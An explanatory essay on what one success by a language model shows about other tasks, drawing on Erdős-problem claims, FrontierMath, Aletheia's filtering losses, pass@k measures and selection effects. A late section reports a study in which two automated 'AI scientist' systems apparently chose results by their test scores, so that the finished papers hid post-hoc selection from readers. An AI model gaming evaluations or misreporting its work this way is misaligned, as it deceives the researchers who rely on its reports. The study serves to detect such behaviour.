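# What one success by a language model shows about other tasks of similar complexity

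## The inference from one success to similar tasks

A language model is a computer program that continues text using patterns learned from a very large body of writing. Language models now write software, pass professional examinations and prove theorems. When one solves a hard problem, people draw conclusions about what else it could solve. They usually reason that because the model did task A, it can do task B, which is about as complex.

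When a person succeeds at one task, people routinely infer that he or she can do others of similar complexity, and they are usually right. The inference is less reliable for language models. "Similar complexity" tends to mean similar complexity for a person, and "can do" has several meanings, some of them much stronger than a single success supports. But the inference is hard to avoid, because people deciding what work to give a model have rarely seen it do that exact work.

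*What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (Harding and Sharadin) describes the core of a language model as a mathematical function that takes a list of tokens (words or pieces of words) and scores every token in its vocabulary as a possible next token. A separate procedure turns the scores into probabilities and picks a token, usually with an element of chance, so the model can answer a question correctly once and wrongly the next time. An *attempt* is one run of a system on one task under stated conditions. The model often runs inside a *harness*, which is software that gives it tools, splits up the work, checks results and calls the model again. When someone reports that "the model" did something, the model and harness often did it together.

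A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. *Contamination* occurs when a model's training text contains a task's solution or a very similar one. The model may then answer correctly from recall. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists contamination as one reason many common tests give limited insight into how models perform in real use.

### Once, reliably, or across the class

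In March 2026 the research organisation Epoch AI announced that a model had solved one of the unsolved mathematical problems in its collection *FrontierMath: Open Problems*. According to Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath*, Kevin Barreto and Liam Price first got a solution out of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro, and a third person, Geby Jaff, got one shortly afterwards. Epoch then ran the problem in its own harness and found that three further systems could solve it "at least some of the time". So these systems can do this. But that sentence could mean any of the following:

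- **Existence:** the system has succeeded on this task at least once.
- **Reliability:** the system succeeds on this task in most attempts, or in some stated share of them.
- **Class:** the system succeeds across a *task class*, meaning the whole set of tasks about which someone is making the claim.

Epoch's announcement shows that a language model can solve a problem in the collection. It doesn't show how reliably, since "at least some of the time" fits a system that succeeds in one attempt out of ten as well as one that succeeds in nine. It also gives almost no support to a claim about the whole class of problems, because only one problem in the collection had been solved at that point. Epoch AI's later description of the collection, *About FrontierMath*, similarly treats AI contributions to research mathematics as "an existence proof" and says that several questions remain.

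Reliability on one problem is also different from the ability to solve others in its class. A system that has memorised a solution may produce it every time and fail on every similar problem. Another system may solve each problem in a class in one attempt out of five, which makes it unreliable on any given problem but still very useful to someone who can run it twenty times and recognise the right answer.

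Let *p* be the probability that a system succeeds in one attempt at a task. A single success shows that *p* is above 0, which refutes the claim that the system can never do the task, while a single failure shows that *p* is below 1, which refutes the claim that it always succeeds. Neither result determines where *p* lies in between. A system with a *p* of 2% has about a 64% chance (1 − 0.98⁵⁰) of succeeding at least once in 50 independent attempts, which is also the chance that a system with a *p* of 98% fails at least once. So a sceptic's screenshot of a failure and an enthusiast's screenshot of a success may both be genuine, and may even come from the same system. Repeated attempts narrow the plausible range of *p*, which a confidence interval quantifies.

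Harding and Sharadin give an extreme example, an imaginary model they call UNIFORM, which ignores its input and picks every token at random. UNIFORM has some non-zero chance of giving any answer that a real model gives. It could, in principle, print a correct proof, but nobody would want to say that it was able to do mathematics. For a long proof, luck this crude is too improbable to take seriously. The more realistic concerns are a large number of unreported attempts, human help, or a solution already in the literature.

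Sometimes one success is enough. A correct proof of an open problem is correct however many attempts failed before it. Harding and Sharadin note that, for harmful abilities, it may be worrying enough that the model succeeds in even one situation. How reliable a system must be before we say it "can" do a task depends on what is at stake, and anyone who makes that claim should state their threshold.

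### Why the inference suits people better than models

When a student solves a very hard algebra problem, a teacher expects her to solve others like it, and easier ones too. *Human Learning about AI* (Dreyfuss and Raux, 2024) calls the assumptions behind this expectation the Ability Model. In this model, an observer knows how difficult each task is but cannot see a person's level of ability. The chance of success rises with ability and falls with difficulty. Success on a harder task is stronger evidence of high ability, and failure on an easier task is stronger evidence of low ability. Psychologists who design standardised tests use models of the same family.

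An example with invented numbers shows how much the inference depends on its assumptions. Suppose half the students in a year are strong and half are weak. A strong student has a 60% chance of solving a hard problem and a 95% chance of solving an easy one, while a weak student's chances are 5% and 70%. With no results to go on, the teacher should give an unknown student a 32.5% chance on a hard problem. If the student solves one hard problem, the probability that she is strong rises from 50% to 92%, and her chance on the next hard problem rises to about 56%. If she has solved only an easy problem, her chance on a hard one rises to just 37%, and if she has failed an easy one, it drops to 13%. One result can change the forecast this much because a single hidden quantity, the student's strength, affects her chances on both problems. If success on each problem had a separate cause, solving the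 first would leave the forecast for a second, hard problem at 32.5%.

A person's success at one task somewhat predicts their success at similar tasks. For example, someone who can do advanced calculus has nearly always learnt arithmetic and algebra. The Ability Model also implies that people rank in the same order on every task, and that tasks have the same order of difficulty for every person. This is not strictly true even of people, and Dreyfuss and Raux describe it as a largely open question for AI systems.

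This inference failed in a study that tested ChatGPT 3.5 on 414 multiple-choice problems from an international mathematics test for schoolchildren. The difficulty of each problem was measured by the share of paid adult participants who got it wrong. ChatGPT did better than the average participant (82% correct against 67%), but its results had no correlation with human difficulty. Its success on a problem most people got wrong was therefore no better a sign that it would solve other problems than its success on one almost everyone got right. Participants asked to predict ChatGPT's answers nonetheless relied on human difficulty. They expected it to do worse on problems that were harder for people, though the slope was about half as steep as for a human test-taker (−0.32 against −0.65). They also raised their forecasts more after seeing it solve a hard problem than an easy one.

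Some participants still misjudged the AI after experience with it. In a further experiment, participants decided 60 times whether to give a problem to a human or to the AI, and learnt the result each time. The researchers had picked the problems so that humans got 78% of the easy set and 23% of the hard set right, while the AI got 66% of both. The best policy was to use humans for the easy set and the AI for the hard one. When the AI had a name and a human manner, 34% of participants were giving it every problem by the end. When it appeared as a plain black box, 15% were. The groups were small (59 and 58 people), but this is the mistake the Ability Model predicts, in which people assume that an AI that beats humans at hard problems also beats them at easy ones.

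*Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) is the largest study of how people extend a model's results from one question to another. It reports 18,972 judgements on questions from 79 benchmark tasks, ranging from law and chemistry to logic puzzles. Each respondent estimated how likely a language model was to answer one question correctly, saw how a model had answered another, and could then revise the estimate. The paper defines a "human generalization function", which gives a person's belief that a model will answer one question correctly after seeing its answer to another.

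For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not revise their view of a model. Seeing its answer about a television comedy, for example, did not change what they expected of its arithmetic. Their revisions were regular enough that a small language model could predict them from the text of the two questions. It scored 0.81 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, while a baseline given only whether the first answer was right scored 0.60. The predictor estimated a 46% chance of revision after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one.

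Vafa and colleagues then tested how well such beliefs matched the performance of eight real models. Their measure gives each forecast *b* the score *yb* + α(1 − *y*)(1 − *b*), where *y* is 1 if the model answered correctly and 0 if it did not, and α is the weight of an unforeseen error relative to a missed opportunity. With α at 1, which fits a user who relies on the model whenever success seems more likely than not, GPT-4 scored highest at 0.569 and the small model Alpaca lowest at 0.466. With α at 99, for a user who wants 99% confidence, GPT-4 scored lowest at 0.379 and Alpaca highest at 0.392. The inference therefore had some value for GPT-4 when errors and missed opportunities counted equally, but misled people when errors counted far more. This reversal is based on a small difference in scores, 500 sampled pairs, and beliefs that the researchers estimated with their predictor instead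 of collecting them afresh.

A hypothetical example in the same work shows how a more capable model can lead to more errors in use. One model correctly answers every arithmetic question and nothing else. Another correctly answers every question in arithmetic and multivariable calculus, but none in single-variable calculus, which students learn before multivariable. The second model appears to know mathematics, so a user relies on it for all three subjects and gets errors in single-variable calculus. A user of the first model sees its limits, uses it only for arithmetic, and gets no errors. The survey found similar cases with real models. Llama-2 70B correctly tracked which player ended up in which position in a football puzzle, and respondents who saw this became more confident that it would solve a nearly identical puzzle, which it got wrong.

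Vafa and colleagues found that people predicted other people's answers more accurately than language models' answers, but their test was small, with two subjects, 15 human test-takers and 585 pairs of questions. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) cites the result as though it were general, which a test of that size can't support.

All these figures describe models from 2023 or earlier, and Dreyfuss and Raux warn against reading theirs as a description of the frontier. Later work has not repeated the surveys on current models, but it points the same way. The 2025 experiment on misperception found that people overestimate how closely the choices of GPT-4o, a 2024 model, match human ones. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) starts from the premise that users still get a correct answer to one prompt and a confident error on another that looks similar. "Jagged"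 is now the usual word for this unevenness, and the International AI Safety Report also uses it. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) offers an explanation. People notice their own errors, recover from them, and compensate for weak spots, as a student does by working harder after a bad mark. Where AI systems lack the processes that produce human performance, the paper argues, human intuitions about what follows from a success will be badly off. This claim has been argued but not measured, and how far it applies to the newest systems, which run with tools and feedback in a loop, remains to be shown.

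### What it means for a model to have a capability

Success on A is evidence of a capability that can't be observed directly, and that capability is the reason to expect success on B. Cognitive scientists have long distinguished between competence and performance. In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020), Firestone defines *competence* as a system's underlying knowledge, the internal rules and states that explain what it can do, and *performance* as the use it makes of that knowledge on a given occasion. A native speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday" has made a performance error but still knows the past tense of "swim". Similarly, poor motor control can hide what infants know about gravity. They drop their toys as though they knew nothing about it, yet they stare longer at an object that floats without support than at one that rests on a surface.

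Firestone is concerned with failures that hide a competence. Successes can also mislead, by suggesting a competence that isn't there, and Harding and Sharadin deal with both. They start with a deliberately naive test that poses one question under one set of conditions and counts the model as having the ability if it succeeds and lacking it if it fails. This is roughly the everyday argument stated as a procedure. To show what is wrong with it, they imagine a man, Kevin, who claims he can tell Ming vases from forgeries. If he judges one vase correctly, he may have been lucky, so a fair test needs a range of vases. If he fails in a badly lit room, he may still have the skill. If he gets every vase right, he may have seen the same vases before with their labels on, or he may be sorting them by condition in a collection where the forgeries happen to be the shabby ones.

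Repeated success on the same material doesn't remove that last difficulty. In a toy example from Harding and Sharadin, a language model is told to output 57 whatever the question, then asked for the sum of 23 and 34. It answers correctly and would do so every time, but its success is no evidence that it can add.

They propose that, roughly, a model has a capability to do something just when it would reliably succeed at it if it "tried". They put "tried" in quotation marks because they do not assume that a model is an agent with intentions. Because the definition is conditional, a different prompt can raise a model's score without giving the model a new capability, and a failure under poor conditions need not count against it. The requirement of reliability excludes lucky successes. They add that an account of capability must also make sense of cases where a model reaches a correct answer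 by doing something else that happens to coincide with the task.

The inference from success on task A to success on task B can fail in two ways, even if the tasks are about equally complex. The success on A may have come from luck, recall or a shortcut rather than a capability. Or it may reflect a capability that is narrower than B requires.

### Writing the claim down in full

It helps to state the claim exactly before looking at any evidence. Terence Tao's *Mathematics in the Age of AI* (2026) offers a template. His "AI Capability Conjecture" is that, at some time soon, some AI tools will manage some research-level tasks in some fields of mathematics. They will do so at some cost, under some degree of human supervision, with some rate of success and to some standard of correctness and quality. Tao observes that specifying each "some" differently produces a great many different conjectures,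 which he roughly divides into weak and strong forms.

On 1 August 2026, Quanta Magazine reported, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model named Astra had made ten mathematical advances, including solutions to three problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, who left hundreds of open questions. Here is the template filled in twice for that announcement.

| Blank | Weak form | Strong form |
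|---|---|---|
| Time | by 1 August 2026 | from September 2026 |
| Tool | Astra, in whatever harness OpenAI used | GPT-6 Astra, in a standard harness |
| Expense | whatever OpenAI spent | at most $300 and 72 hours per problem |
| Supervision | whatever help people gave | none |
| Tasks and fields | three particular Erdős problems | significant open Erdős problems in general |
| Success rate | at least one success on each, in any number of attempts | more than half, on the first attempt |
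| Correctness and quality | a solution that OpenAI reports as correct | a proof that software has checked line by line |

If the announcement is accurate, the weak form is true, and no later failure can make it false. The strong form differs from it in every row of the table, and three successes are far too few to establish it, particularly since companies announce successes more readily than failures. The weak form is still significant. Quanta Magazine quotes Noga Alon of Princeton, who has solved dozens of Erdős problems, as saying that such models are "changing dramatically the way mathematical research is being done". Models can have this effect even at a low success rate, provided that attempts are cheap and someone can check the results.

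One benchmark also tests something very close to the strong form in this case. Erdős problems had become an informal yardstick for AI in mathematics, and Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) presents the new benchmark as a way to add some rigour. Bloom chose its 68 problems, for interest and difficulty, from 652 that were still open (Adamczewski and Bloom, *FrontierMath Erdős*). Each system had to prove or disprove each conjecture without human help, on a budget of $300 per problem, and write the proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Epoch AI allows each model one attempt and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, or 3%.

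So the strong form was false when Epoch tested it. But the score applies only to a particular set of problems and test conditions. All 68 problems were open in August 2026, so the list excludes any that an AI system had solved by then, and Bloom chose among the rest for difficulty. By 29 October, on Epoch's count, somebody had solved 17 of the 68, with or without the help of AI. That count allows any solver, any budget and any number of attempts, so its conditions differ from those of Epoch's test.

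The "tool" row can mislead just as easily. Tao reports on the second batch of First Proof, a project in which mathematicians contribute research problems whose solutions they know but have never posted online. For seven of the ten problems, at least one of four AI systems received a passing grade. This result supports entering 70% under "success rate" if the "tool" row says "the best of four systems, judged afterwards by experts", but not if it names a single system, because the seven passes could have come from different systems.

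## Check the reported success: what was solved, with what help, in how many attempts

Most announcements of a success leave several rows of such a table blank. Four questions help to fill them in:

- Did the system solve the task that people meant?
- Was the answer already in the literature?
- Who helped?
- How many attempts, on how many tasks, lie behind the report?

It makes sense to check the number of attempts last, because a solution to the wrong problem, or one taken from an old paper, is weak evidence however few attempts it took.

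Google DeepMind has published an unusually full account of results from its mathematics agent Aletheia, which runs on the company's Gemini Deep Think model. Between 2 and 9 December 2025, DeepMind ran Aletheia on the 700 problems then listed as open in the mathematician Thomas Bloom's online database of Erdős's problems. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) reports how many answers passed each stage of checking.

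| Stage | Left | Why the others dropped out |
|---|---|---|
| Problems given to Aletheia | 700 | |
| Aletheia's own checker thought the answer might be correct | 212 | 488 did not get past the checker |
| People could grade the answer as right or wrong | 200 | 12 were ambiguous, for example because the question was open-ended |
| Technically correct | 63 | 137 had fundamental flaws |
| Correct on the intended problem | 13 | 50 answered a question Erdős had not meant to ask |
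| Apparently new | 5 | 8 already had a solution in the literature |

### Did the system solve the intended task?

Aletheia includes a component that judges whether each draft answer is correct. People found fundamental flaws in 137 of the 200 gradable answers that this checker had approved, so its approval was poor evidence that an answer was right. Nobody graded the output for the other 488 problems, and it may also have contained some correct answers.

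The drop from 63 to 13 is easier to overlook because the mathematics was correct. Most of the drop came from terms with more than one accepted meaning. The team had not given Aletheia the conventions listed on Bloom's site, so it often chose a legitimate reading that Erdős had not intended, and that reading often made the problem trivial. In other cases, a condition was missing from the website or from Erdős's own writings. For Problem 75, Aletheia correctly solved a non-trivial problem that the site had copied accurately from one of Erdős's papers, but outside experts then pointed out that Erdős's wording in that paper was flawed.

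These 50 answers are weak evidence for or against Aletheia's ability. It solved the problems as written, so the answers are not failures of reasoning. But solving a problem that is easy because a condition is missing doesn't show how the system would do on the hard problem Erdős intended.

Software that checks proofs can't catch this kind of error. When Lean accepts a proof, it confirms that the proof establishes the statement as written in Lean. A person still has to judge whether that statement matches the original question. *From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, makes this distinction throughout. Similarly, code can pass its tests without doing what it was meant to do.

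### Was the answer already in the literature?

For five of the 13 remaining problems, Aletheia found a published solution and used it. For another three, it worked out a solution, and people later found one in print. Feng and colleagues saw no sign of direct copying in its reasoning logs for those three, but they could not rule out contamination, a risk they call "subconscious plagiarism". One of the three, Problem 397, was a variant of a question from China's 2012 selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad. Another, Problem 1089, had been settled by an offhand remark in a 1981 paper, apparently without its authors realising that Erdős had asked the question.

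Checking the literature and the intended meaning took longer than any other stage, including checking the proofs. The count of new solutions fell from nine to five during this work, and may have fallen again since. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* reports four new solutions and nine old ones, and *LeanMarathon* (2026), which describes a system for translating research papers into Lean, also reports four autonomous solutions. Feng and colleagues had warned that their count was an upper bound.

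Language models have more than once been credited with solving open problems whose solutions had already been published. In October 2025 OpenAI announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten Erdős problems listed as open. The Decoder's *Terence Tao says GPT-5.2 Pro cracked an Erdős problem* explains that "found" was technically true, but the model had located existing solutions rather than developed new proofs. On Bloom's site "open" means roughly that at least one professional mathematician searched the internet for a published solution and found none. Two months later Kevin Barreto and Liam Price believed that Problem 333 was the first Erdős problem solved by a language model alone. Within hours of Barreto posting the proof, another user pointed to a 1977 paper in which Erdős himself had settled the question.

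Scientific American reports that AI tools helped move about 100 Erdős problems into the "solved" column in the months after October 2025, mostly through literature search. Finding a forgotten paper is useful, but it supports a forecast of success only on other problems whose solutions are already in print.

Many cases lie between copying and invention. On 4 January 2026, Barreto and Price got a solution to Problem 728 from GPT-5.2 Pro. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) reports that the statement on the website was vague and that at first nobody was sure they had solved the intended version. A forum member who had found earlier solutions to other problems supposedly solved by AI then searched for one to this problem and found none. The mathematical community accepted the result as new. But Barreto stresses in the Aletheia study, which he co-wrote, that the proofs of Problem 728 and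 three others closely follow earlier human arguments.

A new solution may also be easy. Feng and colleagues' experts thought that none of the five apparently new results would make a research paper by itself, and that some were at the level of graduate exercises. They suspect that people had found many such solutions before but had not thought them worth publishing. Tao has pointed out that these problems vary in difficulty by several orders of magnitude and that many never received serious study, so a problem that stayed open for 50 years is not necessarily hard.

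### Who helped?

Problem 728 also shows that people can help a model at many points. Tao described the model's solution as "more or less autonomous", after some initial feedback. Barreto and Price had noticed that GPT-5.2 made little progress when they told it that a problem was unsolved, so they learnt to prompt it as though the problem were easier than it was. Price would give a solution from one chat to a fresh chat to check, and repeat this until he had something that looked workable. For Problem 728, another AI system, Aristotle, translated the proof into Lean and fixed some minor errors.

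None of this makes the proof less impressive as mathematics, but it changes what we can predict from the success. Price was doing by hand what a harness does automatically. Someone who types a question into the same model once and accepts the first reply is using a different system and should expect worse results.

Tao started a public wiki that sorts AI contributions to Erdős problems by the kind of help involved. Jiang and colleagues counted its entries through 30 June 2026. For 57 problems, the editors judged human involvement "non-significant" and knew of no comparable earlier work. For another 61 entries, counted by problem within two categories, people also contributed little, but comparable literature existed. People and AI collaborated significantly on 116 problems. These counts depend on what people chose to record, the categories overlap, and the wiki includes partial and incorrect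 results. Still, someone who hears that "AI solved an Erdős problem" probably shouldn't assume that the AI worked alone.

Successes on harder problems also tend to involve more human help. Tao observed in January 2026 that the more of the work an AI system had done, the simpler the solution tended to be. He attributed this partly to selection, because automated attempts are easy to run in bulk and people therefore use them on long lists of obscure problems, many of which have simple solutions. So a heavily guided success on a hard problem and an unaided success on an easy one don't together show that a system can solve hard problems unaided.

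### How many attempts lie behind the report?

Jiang and colleagues give two reasons why 13 out of 700, or 1.9%, isn't Aletheia's rate of proving theorems. The 13 include problems for which the system only located a solution, and some of the 700 problems were not open, although a website listed them as such. Counting only apparently new results gives 5 out of 700, or 0.7%. Three of those five solve just one part of a problem, so the rate for complete new solutions is 2 out of 700, or 0.3%. For a mathematician deciding whether to read the output, the relevant figure is 13 meaningful answers out of 200 graded, or 6.5%.

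Aletheia's results at least cover attempts as well as successes. Tao writes that most of the public evidence on AI in mathematics comes from uncontrolled conditions and suffers from severe reporting bias, because "successes are announced and failures are not". Adamczewski and Bloom call announced solutions "a numerator without a denominator". Announcements often leave out the number of attempts, the human help, the computing cost and how much the existing literature helped.

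A large number of reported successes doesn't establish a success rate. Jin, Ke and Sui (2026), in *The Gold Rush in AI4Math*, searched the mathematics papers posted to a preprint server between March and August 2026 and found 717 entries for named open problems in papers where AI had made a substantial contribution. The papers' authors described 510 of these, or 71%, as fully resolved. That percentage covers only work that people wrote up and posted, and people rarely write papers about problems on which they and an AI made no progress. OpenAI's collection of mathematical results from October 2026 comes closer to showing how many problems were attempted. The company reports that it posed about 4,000 problems, and Jiang and colleagues count 372 groups of related results in the catalogue. Dividing 372 by 4,000 still doesn't give a success rate, because OpenAI selected and combined the outputs,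 and a group can hold several claims or several proofs of one claim. OpenAI has also withdrawn three of the manuscripts, after a shared sign error undermined a construction that they relied on.

Paata Ivanisvili and Mehmet Mars Seven have tried to record failures as well as successes. Their database, *Problem Hunting with LLMs*, collects attempts by leading models and labels each one through community review. The labels are "incorrect", "technicality" for an answer that misses the intended problem, "known" for one that repeats an existing result, and "accepted" for a verified solution. The first three closely match the losses in the Aletheia study. In January 2026, The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem* reported that the database showed a success rate of 1% to 2%, with most successes on the easier problems. Tao gave the same range that month for a different measure, the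 share of open Erdős problems simple enough for the AI tools of the time to solve with minimal help.

### Why the January rate is out of date

Several stronger results followed within months. In May 2026 a different DeepMind team announced that its best agent had solved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems, or 2.5%, for a few hundred dollars per problem. On 20 May OpenAI announced a much stronger result, on the unit distance problem.

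The problem, which Erdős posed in 1946, is to find how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart when *n* points lie in a plane. Points in a row give *n* − 1 pairs and a square grid gives about 2*n*. Erdős found a rescaled grid that does slightly better, with *n*^(1 + *C*/log log *n*) pairs for some constant *C*. The extra term in the exponent shrinks towards zero as *n* grows, and Erdős conjectured that this would happen even with the best arrangements. OpenAI's model disproved the conjecture. For infinitely many values of *n*, it constructed arrangements with at least *n*^(1 + δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed number above zero. Will Sawin of Princeton later showed that δ can be 0.014.

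This success does well on checks that most others fail. The conjecture was precise, and nine mathematicians published a checked and simplified version of the proof in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026). Noga Alon believes that everyone working in combinatorial geometry had thought about the problem, so obscurity can't explain why it was still open. As for help, OpenAI (2026) says that the model was general-purpose, and that the company neither trained it specifically for mathematics nor aimed it at this problem in particular.

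The number of attempts is less clear. OpenAI says it was testing the model on "a collection of Erdős problems" but does not give the size of the collection or the number of failures. It later measured how often its models solved the unit distance problem with different amounts of computing, but this shows reliability only on a problem picked because a model had already solved it. The model also found a counterexample rather than a proof. Several of the experts OpenAI consulted told Scientific American, in *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*, that a proof of Erdős's conjecture would have been mathematically much richer. A long search for a counterexample may suit a model particularly well because, as Jacob Tsimerman of the University of Toronto put it, AI systems can persist in difficult territory "without getting overwhelmed".

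By the autumn, GPT-6 Astra had scored 3% on FrontierMath Erdős, compared with a success rate of 1% to 2% in January. Even a constant percentage would have been a sign of improvement, because the problems had become harder. The January successes were mostly on easy problems, whereas the FrontierMath set consists of hard ones left after people and AI systems had spent months removing the easier ones. So the January rate shouldn't be quoted as current, and any later rate should be quoted with its date and list of problems.

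### What a selected success is worth as evidence

Suppose that a system has the same probability *p* of solving each of *N* problems, and that its results are independent. It fails on any one problem with probability 1 − *p*, and on all of them with probability (1 − *p*)^*N*. The probability that it solves at least one is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

If *p* is 1% and the system tries 200 problems, the chance that it has at least one success to report is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%.

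One hypothesis is that a system's *p* is 50%, and another is that it is 1%. The strength of evidence for the first over the second is the ratio of the evidence's probability under the first to its probability under the second. If somebody names a single problem in advance, makes one attempt and succeeds, the ratio is 50% to 1%, or 50. If somebody tries 200 problems and reports only that at least one attempt worked, the ratio is nearly 100% to 87%, or about 1.15. The last column of the table gives the probability that *p* is 50%, for a reader who thought the two hypotheses equally likely beforehand.

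| Problems tried | Chance of at least one success if *p* = 1% | Same if *p* = 50% | Ratio | Probability that *p* = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 50% | 50 | 98% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 99.9% | 10.4 | 91% |
| 50 | 39.5% | almost 100% | 2.5 | 72% |
| 200 | 86.6% | almost 100% | 1.15 | 54% |
| 1,000 | 99.996% | almost 100% | 1.00 | 50% |

The announced proof could be the same in every row, but the rows differ in how surprising it would be for a weak system to have produced one.

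Disclosing the failures can reverse the conclusion. Exactly one success in 200 attempts has a probability of 27% if the system's *p* is 1%, and practically zero if it is 50%, so a reader who learns of that result should be almost certain that *p* is closer to 1%. Readers therefore judge companies that leave out the number of attempts more favourably than those that publish it, and it is unfair to hold Aletheia's low percentages against DeepMind when comparing it with a competitor that published only a success.

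*N* has to include the attempts of everyone whose success we would have heard about. If 100 enthusiasts each try two problems and one of them posts a proof, we are seeing the best result of 200 attempts, even though that person made only two. Nobody knows this total for the Erdős problems, which hobbyists, students and several companies have all worked on.

Real problems also differ in difficulty, which makes a selected success even weaker evidence. If a system is certain to solve 2 of the 200 problems and has no chance on the other 198, its average *p* is still 1%, but the probability of at least one success is 100%. In general, for a given average *p*, at least one success is more likely when the problems differ in *p* than when they all have the same *p*, which is the case the formula covers. The success is also likely to be on one of the easy problems, as in Ivanisvili and Seven's database.

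### Two ways to report repeated attempts

When developers run a system several times on each task, they can summarize the results with either of two similarly named measures, which can give very different scores. *pass@k* is the probability that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, and *pass^k* is the probability that all *k* succeed. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, pass@k is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k* and pass^k is *p*^*k*. A benchmark's score on either measure is the average over its tasks.

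Suppose two systems each get 50% of single attempts right on a set of ten tasks. System A has a 50% chance of solving each task, while System B always solves five of them and never solves the other five. With four attempts per task, A has a pass@4 (at least one success) of about 94% and a pass^4 (all four succeed) of about 6%, while B scores 50% on both. A is better for someone who can check the answers. Someone who wants to hand over work without checking it is better off with B, provided they know which five tasks it can do.

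Published scores can use a very large *k*. In Jiang and colleagues' list of results on miniF2F, a 244-problem test of formal theorem proving, DeepSeek-Prover-V2 has a pass@8,192 score of 88.9%, which is the share of problems it proved when allowed up to 8,192 attempts at each. Making many attempts is sensible here because Lean can reject the bad proofs automatically, but a user can't infer from this score how often a single attempt would succeed.

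More careful reports give both pass@1, the success rate for a single attempt, and pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. *h1* (2026), which presents a theorem-proving system of the same name, reports both for a handful of Erdős problems, with 16 runs per problem when the system uses Gemini 3.1 Pro. On Problem 125, all 16 runs ended in time-out errors, which the paper counts as failures. Excluding them as technical faults would reduce the number of attempts counted and raise the reported success rate.

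A single "attempt" can involve an enormous amount of computation. In September 2026 OpenAI published a claimed resolution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. By the company's account, about 10,000 agents running at the same time exchanged some 2.7 million messages and produced about 130 billion tokens in 88 hours. Whether this is called one attempt or many thousands matters less than whether the report states how many agents, tokens and hours were used, because a success at that scale is little evidence of what the same model would do in an afternoon.

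### When the system does the selecting

So far people have chosen which successes to announce, but some AI systems now make that selection themselves before anyone sees the result. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) tested two "AI scientist" systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, which plan machine learning experiments, run them and write papers on the findings.

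Researchers in this field normally divide their data into three parts. They fit a program to the training data, compare versions of it on the validation data, and use the test data only once, to measure how well the chosen version works on new cases. If they try many versions on the test data and report the best score, part of that score is luck. This practice, called *post-hoc selection*, has the same effect as announcing one success out of 200 attempts without mentioning the other 199.

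To find out whether the two systems did this, Luo and colleagues gave them an invented task, learning a hidden rule that accepts or rejects sequences of coloured shapes. They collected 20 research projects for each system and selected five candidate results from each project that ranked in the same order on training, validation and test scores. They then made a second version of each set with the test scores reversed, so that the candidate with the best training and validation scores had the worst test score, and vice versa. A system that ignored the test scores would make the same choice in both versions. Each system chose ten times from each set, making 200 choices per version.

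Agent Laboratory picked the candidate with the best training and validation scores in 78.5% of the original trials and 43.5% of the reversed ones. For The AI Scientist v2, the figure fell from 82% to 31.5%. Part of this shift is defensible, because a program that does well in training and badly on new data may have learnt quirks of the training set, and a careful researcher would also hesitate to choose it. But that can't fully explain the results for The AI Scientist v2, which chose the candidate with the *worst* training and validation scores in 49% of the reversed trials and none of the original ones.

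The finished papers gave little sign of post-hoc selection. Luo and colleagues asked a language model to audit a mixed set of projects, half of which contained it. The model classified 53.5% of them correctly from the papers alone, close to the 50% expected from guessing, and 70% when it also had the system's logs and code. The projects came from the 2025 versions of two systems working on an artificial task, and newer systems may behave differently. The logs are still worth requesting for anyone who wants to know how many attempts were behind an automated result, because the paper may not mention them all.

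### When a selected success is still worth having

A success selected from many attempts still proves that success is possible, even without a success rate. The best of many test scores is probably too high, but a valid proof is valid no matter how many failed attempts were discarded. The result may also be valuable to other people. Mathematicians including Bloom later used techniques related to those in the unit distance proof to disprove a version of another well-known Erdős conjecture, about sums and products of numbers.

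Whether a low success rate is good enough then depends on cost. If each attempt costs *a* and a share *p* of attempts succeed, the average cost per success is *a*/*p*. Adamczewski and Bloom apply this to GPT-6 Astra's result on their benchmark. At $300 per attempt and a success rate of 3%, one solution costs about $10,000, which they suggest may be modest for an important open problem.

That sum leaves out the cost of checking, which Lean keeps low on their benchmark but which can otherwise exceed the cost of the attempts. In the Aletheia study, people graded 200 answers to find five apparently new results, or 40 answers for each. If an expert needed two hours per answer (an invented figure), each result would take 80 hours of expert time, and three of the five were only partial. If Aletheia had written its proofs in Lean, automatic proof checking could have removed the 137 flawed answers,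 but not the 50 that missed the point or the eight that were already in the literature. Those 58 took the longest to sort out. Feng and colleagues add that people who claim AI speeds up science usually count the time saved by successes and leave out the time spent on everything else.

According to Tao, sites such as Bloom's hold dozens of AI-generated proofs, many of which no expert has yet volunteered to vouch for. In several cases, the submitters have said they aren't qualified to judge the proofs themselves. Bloom told Quanta Magazine that people now post 100- to 200-page papers that an AI system has written and checked, and that no human has read or will read.

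Mathematics is also a favourable case because its proofs can in principle be checked step by step. A system that is right one time in 40 is useless for tasks where nobody can tell a right answer from a wrong one without redoing the work, such as making a forecast or a diagnosis from incomplete records.

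## Say in what respect the other tasks are similar

A genuine success supports a forecast about other tasks only if they resemble the first one in some respect that affects whether the model succeeds. "Similar complexity" leaves that respect open. It can mean at least five things:

- **Human working time:** how long a skilled person takes to do the task.
- **Human difficulty:** what share of people fail at the task, or how hard they rate it.
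- **Number of steps:** how many operations a known method needs.
- **Formal complexity:** what kind of abstract machine could carry out the task, and in particular how much memory it would need.
- **Closeness to training data:** how often the task, or something like it, occurs in the material on which developers trained the model.

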